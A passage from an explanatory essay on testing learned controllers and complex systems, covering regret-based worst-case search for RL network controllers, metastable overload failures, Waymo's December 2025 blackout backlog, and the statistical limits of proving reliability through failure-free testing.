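| Fast link with occasional packet loss | 10 | 90 | 80 |

**Random sampling** is the simplest method. If most possible scenarios resemble the steady link, most samples will too. If one scenario in a million causes a serious failure, 1,000 random runs have about a 0.1% chance of including one. But if the tester draws scenarios as often as they occur in reality, the share of runs that fail estimates how often the system will fail in use, which the other two methods do not provide.

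**Searching for the lowest score** means using the result of each run to choose harder conditions for the next. In the table, this search would select the link with almost no capacity, where the controller scores 3. An engineer would learn little from this result, because no other controller does much better on that link. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, object that earlier searches of this kind often selected network outages, where no controller could succeed.

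Regret is the gap between a system's performance in a scenario and the best performance achievable in that scenario. **Searching for the highest regret** would select the fast link with occasional packet loss.

A tester can also make the search for low scores more useful by restricting it. In *CCLab*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used an adversary, a program that learns by trial and error how to make a congestion controller do badly by changing the link's bandwidth while the controller is running. They limited the changes, for instance by requiring them to be fairly smooth. They also measured the share of the available bandwidth each controller used, so a controller on a slow link could still get full marks.

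Under these conditions, Canopy and Orca, two controllers built with machine learning, lost 7% and 12% of their performance. Four conventional controllers lost between 17% (Vegas) and 30% (TCP LP). In another experiment, the adversary falsified the controllers' measurements of the shortest round-trip time by up to 50% without changing the network. Canopy lost 3% and Orca 8%, while Vegas lost 10% and BBR, which estimates the capacity of the path and sends at that rate, lost 15%.

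Chen and colleagues conclude that learned controllers are generally more robust, and suggest that they adjust more precisely when bandwidth changes. However, these percentages compare each controller with its own performance in normal conditions, so they don't show how well another controller could have performed in the same difficult conditions. TCP LP's loss was also large partly because its designers meant it to give way to other traffic at the first sign of congestion, and the adversary repeatedly triggered this response while bandwidth was available.

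### How REGUARD searches for regret

Hè and colleagues built a program called REGUARD to find scenarios with high regret. They applied it to three controllers built with machine learning. Sage does congestion control, Pensieve chooses the picture quality for each piece of a streamed video, and Park distributes jobs among servers.

The tester first defines the feasible set, the set of scenarios that REGUARD may consider. A scenario e is a sequence of conditions, one for each time step. For Sage, each condition consists of the link's bandwidth, delay and packet loss. The tester writes constraints, such as that loss never exceeds 0.01% or that bandwidth changes no faster than a certain rate, and a scenario is feasible if it satisfies all of them.

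REGUARD then needs a score. J(controller; e) is the total reward that a controller earns on average in scenario e. Sage's reward is higher when it uses more of the link's capacity, and lower when it causes delay or loses packets. The regret is

R(e) = J(best reference; e) − J(controller; e)

Finding the best possible decisions for a whole scenario is usually infeasible. For a video in 48 pieces with six quality levels, there are 6⁴⁸ sequences of choices, a number with 38 digits. REGUARD therefore uses the highest score from a portfolio of known methods as its reference. For Sage, the portfolio is BBR, Cubic and NewReno, and REGUARD runs all three and Sage through the same scenario. The three methods have different strengths, so one may do well where the others fail.

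A fair comparison requires testing all four controllers under the same conditions. REGUARD gives each one its own copy of an emulated network, which carries real packets from real operating-system software over an imitation link. The link changes in the same way at the same time in every copy, and one controller's packets cannot delay another's.

A separate learning program, the outer search, chooses the scenarios. At each step it observes the state of the network under the tested controller and sets the conditions for the next step. Its reward is the regret, so it receives no reward for an outage that every controller handles equally badly. Over many runs, it learns to produce conditions that the tested controller handles badly but at least one known method handles well.

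### What the guarantee covers

Hè and colleagues prove a theorem about how close the scenario they find is to the worst one in the feasible set. Let R(e) be the exact regret, measured against the best possible reference, and let R̂(e) be the regret that REGUARD measures with its practical reference. Call the scenario it finds ẽ and the true worst scenario e\*. Two errors can separate them:

- ε is the search error. It is the most by which the measured regret of ẽ can fall short of the highest measured regret in the feasible set.
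- δ(e\*) is the reference error. It is the most by which the practical reference can fall short of the best one in the true worst scenario.

The theorem states that

R(ẽ) ≥ R(e\*) − ε − δ(e\*)

The proof combines three inequalities. First, R(ẽ) ≥ R̂(ẽ), because a weaker reference can only lower the measured regret. Second, R̂(ẽ) ≥ R̂(e\*) − ε, because the search came within ε of the highest measured regret. Third, R̂(e\*) ≥ R(e\*) − δ(e\*), by the definition of δ.

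Suppose REGUARD measures a regret of 60 in the scenario it finds, and the tester knows that ε is at most 5 and δ(e\*) at most 10. The worst regret in the feasible set is then between 60 and 75. In practice, nobody knows these errors. Hè and colleagues say that the theorem is conditional and that they do not claim a learning program will always come within a given ε. If the search misses a small region where the measured regret is 95, then ε is 35, and the tester cannot tell from the output.

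The lower limit is valid even if the search performed badly. If a tester measures a regret of 60 in a feasible scenario, the worst case must be at least 60. A search can therefore prove that a controller has a serious weakness, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the controller has none.

Both limits depend on the tester's choices. If the constraints exclude packet loss above 0.01%, the result does not apply to a network that loses 1% of its packets. The worst case may also be irrelevant if the constraints allow conditions that never occur. Regret compares the software only with the best of the reference methods that the tester allows, so a scenario in which all of them perform badly will have low regret even if an engineer could design something better.

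### The failures REGUARD found

Hè and colleagues summarise the losses on the three controllers as 43–64%, but that range describes only Sage and Park. Sage's average gap to the best reference was 63.8% in the scenarios that REGUARD found, compared with 1.7% in normal ones. Park's gap in completion time was 43.5%, compared with 0.3%. For Pensieve, they report the gap on a logarithmic scale, as 4.84 compared with 1.09.

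In one scenario, the link was fast but occasionally lost packets, and Sage achieved 94% less throughput than BBR. Sage reacted to the losses by sending far less, while BBR continued to send at close to the link's capacity. In another scenario, the bandwidth repeatedly fell from 150 megabits per second to 5 and then recovered. After the longest slow period, BBR took 0.95 seconds to increase its window above 1,000 packets, while Sage took 1.85 seconds to exceed 100.

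Park failed in a stranger way, sending 76.3% of all jobs to one slow server in the scenarios that REGUARD found, compared with only 5.6% on normal workloads. At least one fast server was idle at 98% of Park's decisions in those scenarios. In one case, a few bursts of large jobs among a stream of small ones were enough to cause the failure. An operator would not have expected it from an average score. Hè and colleagues found that further training on the difficult scenarios made Sage worse in normal conditions. They then used what they had discovered to write rules that correct the controllers while they run.

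Regret is harder to interpret for Pensieve. In the most extreme mismatch, Pensieve chose a quality of 4,300 kilobits per second when the link could carry only one kilobit per second, while the reference chose 300. At that speed, one second of video takes five minutes to download at the lower quality and more than an hour at the higher. The reward subtracts a penalty for every second of waiting, so the regret is very large, but any viewer would have given up in both cases. Measuring regret therefore doesn't remove every hopeless condition, and the tester still has to exclude the remaining ones from the feasible set. Pensieve's reference also knows the bandwidth for the next few pieces of video in advance, so no controller in use could avoid all of that regret.

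Random sampling was second only to REGUARD on two of the three controllers, although Hè and colleagues argue that nearly all of its effort goes to scenarios where every controller succeeds or every controller fails. On Sage, it found an average gap of 40.7%, almost two-thirds of REGUARD's. On Pensieve, it found much larger gaps than three published search methods did. On Park, one of those three methods came second, with a gap of 7.05%. A tester who cannot build a regret search may still learn a lot from random scenarios, at least when failures are as common as they were here.

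These results do not contradict those of Chen and colleagues. REGUARD searched for the weaknesses of learned controllers and used conventional ones as references. A search with Cubic as the target and Sage in the portfolio might also find large gaps. The two teams also tested different learned controllers. Sage's reward leaves out fairness between senders, so a controller that held back to benefit other senders would appear to perform badly. Anyone choosing between Sage and BBR for a shared link would need to test fairness separately.

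### When the simulator is wrong

All of these searches run on imitations of the real world. REGUARD tested Pensieve and Park in simulators and Sage in an emulator. A simulator leaves some things out and gets others wrong, which can cause false alarms and missed failures.

A search for failures tends to produce false alarms. Suppose a simulator is accurate almost everywhere but makes one controller react too slowly in a few odd conditions. Random sampling will seldom include those conditions, but a program that maximises regret will tend to select them because the simulator's error raises their score. The top-scoring scenario may therefore show a fault in the simulator rather than in the controller. Testers can check this by replaying the scenario on real equipment or in a different simulator, much as Winstein and Balakrishnan did with Remy's tables.

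Missed failures are harder to deal with, because there is nothing to replay. If a simulator has no wet roads, no search will reveal that a car misreads reflections on them. A simulation of a single server cannot show what happens when many overloaded machines repeatedly send requests to each other. Engineers use load tests to investigate that.

Simulator error also limits attempts to calculate how often a rare failure will occur. Suppose the car in front brakes hard on ice in one trip out of 100,000, and a driverless car crashes in a tenth of those cases. That makes one crash per million trips. In 10,000 randomly simulated trips, the braking would probably not occur even once. Rare-event simulation makes such conditions more common and then corrects for the change. The tester might include hard braking on ice in half of the 10,000 trips. Since it is now 50,000 times as common as in reality,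 each crash counts as only 1/50,000 of a crash. If 500 of the 5,000 icy trips end in a crash, the estimate is

500 × (1/50,000) ÷ 10,000 = 0.000001

or one crash per million trips, as it should be.

The calculation needs the real frequency of each condition, which developers often do not have. Conditions also tend to occur together. If low sun is most common during the morning rush, multiplying its overall frequency by that of heavy traffic underestimates how often the two coincide. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, argue that manufacturers can obtain representative frequencies only by collecting data from customers' cars, and they are developing a method for doing so.

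Knowing exactly how often each condition occurs would not correct errors in the simulator's physics. If the simulated tyres grip ice too well, the real car might crash in 30% of the icy trips, compared with 10% in the simulator. The true rate would then be three crashes per million trips, while the simulator's estimate would be one per million. Running ten million simulated trips instead of 10,000 would make that estimate more precise, but it would still be one per million.

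## Overload: when normal parts add up to a failing whole

Engineers load-test a service by sending it more and more requests until it slows down, then run it somewhat below that level. The test measures how much traffic the service can handle when nothing has disturbed it. After a brief disturbance, the same service may be able to handle only half as much, even if every machine is working and the code has no bugs. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, call this a metastable failure, in which a temporary trigger causes a collapse and the system's own feedback sustains it after the trigger ends.

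### A database whose clients retry

One example is a database that answers quickly as long as it receives fewer than 300 queries a second. Its clients, the programs that send the queries, retry if they get no answer within one second. At 280 queries a second, the system works normally.

Suppose something then stalls the database for a few seconds. Every client waits more than a second and sends its query again, so 280 requests a second become 560 queries a second. When the stall ends, the database cannot keep up with that load, so answers still take more than a second and the clients keep retrying. The database also spends much of its time on queries the clients have already given up on. The cause of the stall has gone, but the overload will last as long as 280 requests a second keep arriving.

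To end the overload, the operator has to reduce demand below 150 requests a second, so that the database can handle two queries for every request. Answers then arrive within a second, the clients stop retrying, and demand can return to 280 requests a second.

| Requests per second | Queries without retries | Queries with one retry each | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 140 | 280 | Stable |
| 200 | 200 | 400 | Vulnerable |
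| 280 | 280 | 560 | Vulnerable |

In the stable state, the system recovers from a temporary overload by itself. In the vulnerable state, it handles its normal load, but a temporary overload can tip it into the metastable failure state, where it remains overloaded and does very little useful work.

The database can therefore handle 280 requests a second before the stall, but the same load overwhelms it afterward. Testing it at 280 gives a correct result only for a database that has not just stalled. The tuning covered that load, but not immediately after a disturbance.

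### Why efficient systems are vulnerable

To stay stable at 280 requests a second, the service would need a database that can handle more than 560 queries a second, nearly twice the present capacity. The extra hardware would sit idle except after a rare stall. An operator who tunes for speed and cost will remove it, because response times and error rates look just as good without it and the bill is lower.

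*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) gives a more extreme example. A database that can handle 300 queries a second sits behind a cache, a fast store of recent answers. If the cache can answer 90% of requests, the service can handle 3,000 a second. If the cache then fails at that load, all 3,000 reach the database, ten times its capacity. The queries may time out before their answers get into the cache, in which case the cache stays empty and the overload continues. A better cache makes the possible overload larger. If it answered 99% of requests, the same database could support 30,000 requests a second, and losing the cache would send the database a hundred times its capacity.

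Huang and colleagues give a general formula for the load below which a system is stable:

stable limit = normal capacity ÷ (w_L × w_C)

Here w_L is the largest factor by which feedback can multiply the load, and w_C is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. In the retry example, w_L is 2 and w_C is 1, so the limit is 300 ÷ 2 = 150. The limit would be 100 if clients could retry twice, and no load would be stable if they could retry without limit.

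Above the limit, a system becomes more vulnerable as its normal load rises. In the same model, it is certain to recover if feedback during the disturbance multiplies the load by less than the ratio of normal capacity to normal load. At 280 requests a second, that ratio is 300 ÷ 280, so the database is certain to recover only if retries add less than about 7% to the load. At 200 requests a second, they must add less than 50%. A short disturbance may end before many clients have retried, which keeps the added load small.

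The timeout matters for the same reason. A short timeout helps clients recover quickly from a small problem, but it also makes retries start sooner during a large one. An engineer who chooses the timeout from the response times of healthy calls alone will miss this second effect. According to Huang and colleagues, a power loss triggered an outage of Amazon's SimpleDB database service in 2014, and a short timeout contributed to it.

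### What sustained real outages

Huang and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 failures that seemed to be metastable. They added one from Twitter, where two of them worked. The 22 failures came from 11 organisations and included at least four of the 15 major outages in a decade at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business.

About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as faulty configuration changes or unnoticed bugs. Surges in demand contributed to about 35% of the incidents, and many incidents had more than one trigger. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Outages of four to ten hours were the most common, and one at IBM lasted more than three days.

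A trigger can also reduce capacity while demand stays the same. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Interference from another program cuts its capacity to 600, and retries then double the load to 1,400. When the interference stops, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400.

Engineers often began by repairing the trigger, such as by undoing a configuration change, but that does not end the failure once the feedback is sustaining it. In more than half of the incidents, they had to turn away part of the demand. Engineers who did not understand the feedback could not tell how much to turn away, which prolonged the outages. In December 2021, a planned expansion at AWS overloaded a network, connections timed out, and the resulting retries caused further timeouts. That outage lasted more than nine hours.

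At Twitter, the feedback reduced capacity. The software regularly searched its memory for data it no longer needed, a process called garbage collection. As more jobs queued, the searches had more memory to cover and took longer, which slowed the jobs and made the queue grow further. A load test, which companies run to expose such problems, triggered the feedback on a busy day. Engineers reduced the load three times, but the success rate stayed below its target for many minutes until they restarted the service.

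These figures cover only outages serious enough for a public report. Some reports left out details, so Huang and colleagues had to judge the mechanism themselves. Their study is good evidence that metastable failures cause some of the worst outages, but it does not show what share of all outages they cause. The problem also occurs outside computing. Brooker (2021) welcomed Bronson and colleagues' paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because specialists in control systems, health care and operations research already knew of similar problems.

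### Finding the tipping point in advance

Bronson and colleagues describe metastable failures as much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, try to find these failures before they happen. They consider it infeasible to do this by testing alone. Whether a service collapses depends on settings such as the timeout and queue length, on the size and duration of the trigger, and on the random timing of requests. Tests of the actual service run in real time on real servers, and people have to set them up and clean up afterwards. As with driving scenarios, there are far too many combinations to try them all, and running each one once could still miss a failure that depends on chance.

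Isaacs and colleagues therefore begin with a mathematical model that describes the service with two numbers: how many requests are in the queue and how many are waiting to be retried. For every pair of values, the model calculates how the two numbers will probably change next. A computer can draw these changes as a map of arrows in milliseconds. In one region of the map, the arrows lead to an empty queue, and in another they lead to a long queue that does not clear.

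The main example is a server that can handle ten requests a second and normally receives five. Clients wait five seconds for an answer and retry up to five times, and the queue can hold 150 requests. On the map, the tipping point is at about 40 requests in the queue and 30 waiting for a retry.

The researchers then checked this prediction in a simulation. They sent five requests a second for five minutes, 15 a second for ten minutes, and five a second again for half an hour. The service never recovered. When they repeated the simulation with a queue that could hold only 35 requests, the service recovered.

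The server handles ten requests a second, so a request at the back of a queue of 150 waits about 15 seconds. Clients give up after five seconds, so the server is mostly producing answers nobody is waiting for. A request at the back of a queue of 35 waits only about 3.5 seconds, so its answer arrives in time. The server then completes about ten requests a second while only five new ones arrive, and the backlog shrinks. In normal operation, an engineer might well prefer the longer queue, because it turns away fewer requests during brief surges.

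After the simulation, Isaacs and colleagues use an emulator that runs on real servers with real communication software but does no work for each request. The last step is a stress test of the real service, using one combination of settings and load that the earlier steps predict will make it fail. Each step is more realistic than the one before but takes more resources to run, so each has to narrow down the cases that the next one tests. A few dozen simulations can check the results from many thousands of runs of the mathematical model.

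The model is fast because it replaces the exact timers with probabilities that have the same average, but its predictions become less accurate as retries multiply. The simulator was also inexact. After the surge, the share of requests that were retries was 20% higher in the emulator than in the simulator, and the researchers had not yet found out why. If the model wrongly marks a combination as safe, engineers may never test it. Isaacs and colleagues themselves think the earlier steps have little practical value until a test of the real service confirms them.

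### Parts that recover alone but not together

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause of such failures in how the parts of a system affect each other. On its own, a server will work through its queue after a surge and return to normal, and a client will stop retrying once it has its answers. But the client's retries lengthen the server's queue, and a server that handles requests in order spends time on old retries, which delays the answers that clients still need.

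Farahbakhsh and colleagues give each part a number, its potential, which measures how far it is from a good state. The potential is zero in a good state, and the part's own actions never increase it. A server's potential could be the number of queued requests beyond what it can serve in one step. Engineers can then check each pair of parts to see whether an action of one can raise the other's potential, or fail to lower it when it is above zero. If these effects form a cycle, the system has what the researchers call a metastable fault.

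They prove that a metastable failure cannot occur without such a cycle. Engineers who find none can rule out this kind of failure if their model includes every relevant part and effect. A cycle may still be harmless, because the outcome also depends on the order in which the parts do their work. A server that answers new requests before retries can escape the collapse without rejecting any requests. Clients can also prevent it by waiting longer after each failed attempt.

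Farahbakhsh and colleagues therefore object to treating metastable failure as a kind of overload, for which the standard remedy is to reduce demand. A definition based on overload would also miss an incident they describe at a large gaming platform, where the number of active servers kept rising and falling. However, they have applied their method to simplified models of systems, and they call it a modest first step towards analysing the software that companies run. Retries are so common that the check for cycles will probably flag many services that never collapse. To find out which of these services are in danger, engineers would still need to simulate how each one behaves after a disturbance, as Isaacs and colleagues did.

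### The San Francisco blackout

Queues can also form when people handle requests. Waymo employs remote staff to answer questions from its driverless taxis when the driving software cannot reliably determine how to proceed. Requesting help is a fallback, an action a system takes when it or its monitor detects that it cannot proceed normally.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's statement on the blackout, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and it waited until someone answered. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some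 cars stood still at junctions.

In a more detailed account to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that some signals had failed by noon, but its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and answers took longer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Nine minutes earlier, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), the mayor had texted the company's chief executive that a car was keeping a fire engine from an active fire.

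Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some stops had causes other than dark signals, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, and that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Its figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis appears to count stops, and one car can stop several times.

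Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that on 9 January 2026 a Waymo representative declined to tell the commission how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Waymo released the figures three weeks later.

### How a backlog of questions grows

Such a queue can form quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 staff each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary day, 20 requests arrive each minute, and almost every car gets an answer within about 30 seconds. A manager who sees those response times might conclude that the company employs too many people.

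A blackout then raises the number of requests to 60 a minute for ten minutes. Each minute, 20 more arrive than the staff can clear, so after ten minutes 200 cars are waiting. The next request will wait five minutes before anyone reads it. If requests fall back to 20 a minute, the staff will clear the backlog in another ten minutes. But a stopped car can block other cars, which may then send requests too. If these extra requests keep the total at 45 a minute, the queue will keep growing after the lights come back on.

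In that last case, the jam would be a metastable failure. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed in pictures of the blackout that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, and speculated that poor handling of the queue might have caused spiralling delays. We can't tell whether this happened, because Waymo suspended its service while part of the city was still without power, before anyone could see whether the jam would outlast its trigger.

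### A fallback has a tuned range too

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and it says they worked well in smaller outages. A large blackout with a large fleet was a new condition, even though dark signals were familiar for each car. Testing one car at one dark signal would have revealed little about the danger, because the delay depended on how many other cars were requesting confirmation at the same time.

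Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the problem an "operational management failure". Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to make operators provide backup remote staff, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles was already drafting rules on remote drivers.

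Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco, but at a city hearing in March 2026 it declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars. Outsiders cannot calculate when the next backlog would form without knowing how many assistants are on duty and how often cars ask for help. With more staff, the company could handle more requests at once, but a larger emergency could still produce too many. If an emergency also cut wireless communications, the cars could not reach any staff.

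Waymo's own changes mainly reduce the number of requests. It can now mark an area as blacked out, and *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that a company manager told the hearing that cars there need not ask about dark signals. An internal alert also warns staff when such requests suddenly increase. These measures should help in another blackout. But Waymo cars have since blocked San Francisco streets in conditions that a warning about dark signals does not cover. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that some ran out of battery in holiday traffic in July 2026, and *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that others got stuck on flooded streets that November.

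## How much failure-free testing can prove

Waymo's confirmation requests had worked well in smaller power cuts, so the company had some reason to expect them to work in a larger one. Simple statistics can measure how strongly a run of successes predicts another success, but the calculation depends on assumptions that tuned software often violates.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, where a trial might be one request, one mile or one hour, and the outcome of one trial does not affect the next. The chance that it completes n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can ask how large p could be before such a clean run becomes surprising. By convention, "surprising" often means a chance below 5%. The limit is therefore the value of p for which

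(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n failure-free trials is about 3/n. For example, 3,000 successful requests support the claim that the system fails at most once in 1,000.

If the true failure rate were above the bound, fewer than one in 20 tests of this length would finish without a failure. This doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. Nor is the bound an estimate of the rate, which may be far lower or even zero. A single failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester then needs over 50% more trials to support the same claim.

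### One failure in a billion hours

For civil airliners, a common target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years on one machine. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) estimates that even a system that just met this target would have about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

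Testing several copies at once shortens the wait but does not reduce the total hours of testing needed. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester with one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies the wait would be 114 years, but testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

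Testers can sometimes run software faster than real time. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait falls to 1.3 years. But a flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second, which leaves little idle time to skip. Computers have become much faster since 1993, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that very long simulated tests are now feasible. Testers then have to worry more about whether they can trust the test equipment, including the program that checks each answer.

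Engineers can also test a program, repair each bug they find, and extrapolate the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure fell from 98% per input after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last of them would take 340,000 years. The bugs that cause the most frequent failures appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and repairing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

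### What earlier experience can add

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics can combine that knowledge with the results. Littlewood and Strigini first consider an observer who starts with no knowledge at all. After t₀ hours without failure, this observer's probability that the system will survive another t hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. An observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving it an even chance of running another billion.

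An observer who knows more about the software beforehand can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of its strength then comes from what they believed before the test. In one example, engineers are willing to test for 1,000 hours and want an even chance that the software will run for another million without failing. To reach that conclusion, they essentially have to begin the test already believing in an even chance of a million failure-free hours.

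That belief could come from a development method that has worked before. If all n earlier projects succeeded and the observer has no other information, the probability that the next will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this is 11/12, which leaves a chance of about 8% that the new system misses its target. Even this figure assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software projects are.

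### Why redundant programs fail together

Redundancy appears to avoid the need for such long tests. Three teams write separate programs for the same task, and the aircraft acts on the majority answer. Suppose each program gives a wrong answer to one input in a million. Testers could establish this with 3 million correct answers in a row, which takes five weeks at one input a second. If the programs fail independently, two or more will fail on the same input about three times in a trillion, which at the same rate is about one system failure in 90 million hours.

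The calculation holds only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each. Versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would imply. Testers cannot easily measure this overlap in a very reliable system, because joint failures are too rare to observe. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably not include a joint failure.

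One reason programs fail together is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two programs each fail on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in a million. But if all their failures occur among the hardest 1% of inputs, and each program independently fails on 10% of those, both will fail on one input in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Neural networks tuned on the same photographs are likely to have this problem, since a condition missing from the photographs will be hard for all of them.

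In the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, redundant programs were more reliable than single ones, but the gain was much smaller than it would have been if the programs had failed independently.

### Is a numerical target worth having?

Aviation authorities responded to this difficulty by certifying software without a numerical failure rate. Their guidance, DO-178B, specified good engineering practice instead. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that some people used their earlier argument to defend this position. Others wanted better practices but considered probabilities useless for design faults. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed with both groups, arguing that without probabilities nobody can say which set of practices gives better grounds for confidence.

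They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system. For example, under British guidelines from the early 1990s, engineers were never to assume that critical nuclear software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, demonstrating that failure rate takes 30,000 failure-free demands, which is feasible with simulated emergencies. The plant then needs a separate safety mechanism to reduce the risk further. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Where they can, they may miss opportunities to reduce risk if they only follow a standard.

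For very simple programs, Littlewood and Strigini suggest estimating the probability that the program has no faults and so will never fail, however long it runs. This approach is little help with a pedestrian detector, because nobody can write the specification that a perfect detector would satisfy.

### Miles without a death

The target for driving is less demanding than for aviation, since people crash often. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated that driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

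This is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would take even longer because deaths would be rarer. Injuries are more common than deaths, with about 77 reported per 100 million miles, so roughly 4 million miles without an injury would support the claim that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

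Kalra and Paddock concluded that manufacturers could not demonstrate safety by test driving before they sold cars to the public. Waymo has since accumulated its miles mostly by carrying passengers. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. This is close to 275 million, but it does not prove that the cars cause fewer deaths, because the 275 million applies only to a record with no deaths and the benchmark covers all American roads and vehicles, including motorcycles. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) notes that the company does not yet have enough miles to report deaths separately.

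The record on injuries is much more informative. Waymo reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. It also reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, a reduction of 95%, which implies that human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes and Waymo's cars had about three. A count of three could be low by luck, but if the comparison with human drivers is right, the long-run reduction is still very likely to be at least 86%.

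Smaller samples show far less. Earlier in 2026, Waymo reported no serious crashes in Atlanta, where a typical driver would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 30% chance of also having none.

### Independent checks on the record

Waymo uses police reports to estimate how often people would have crashed on the same streets. According to Clubic, it applies a 32% correction for injury crashes because drivers do not always report them. An error in that correction would change the percentages, but only an enormous error would eliminate a 95% difference.

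The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison using 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Because companies must report even trivial contacts to the federal government, the researchers first judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They estimated that only 22% of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles would have been reported, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* (2026).

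TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

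The IIHS could make this comparison only because Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, which other companies are not required to do. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) quotes the institute's president as saying that the current data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion. It also reports two objections to the comparison. The average human driver may be distracted or in an old car, so some of the difference may be due to modern equipment such as automatic emergency braking. Philip Koopman, who had called the San Francisco blackout a management failure, argues that aggregate safety figures can serve as public relations that plays down unusual cases.

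The first objection matters more to someone choosing between a robotaxi and a new car than to a pedestrian, who already shares the road with old cars and distracted drivers. The second is harder to answer, and more miles of the same kind would not answer it.

### A good average and a rare condition

When Waymo published an earlier update, its cars had driven 170 million miles. Suppose a certain kind of failure had never occurred in those miles. The rule of three then gives a different upper bound on the failure rate for each driving condition, depending on how many of the miles were driven in that condition.

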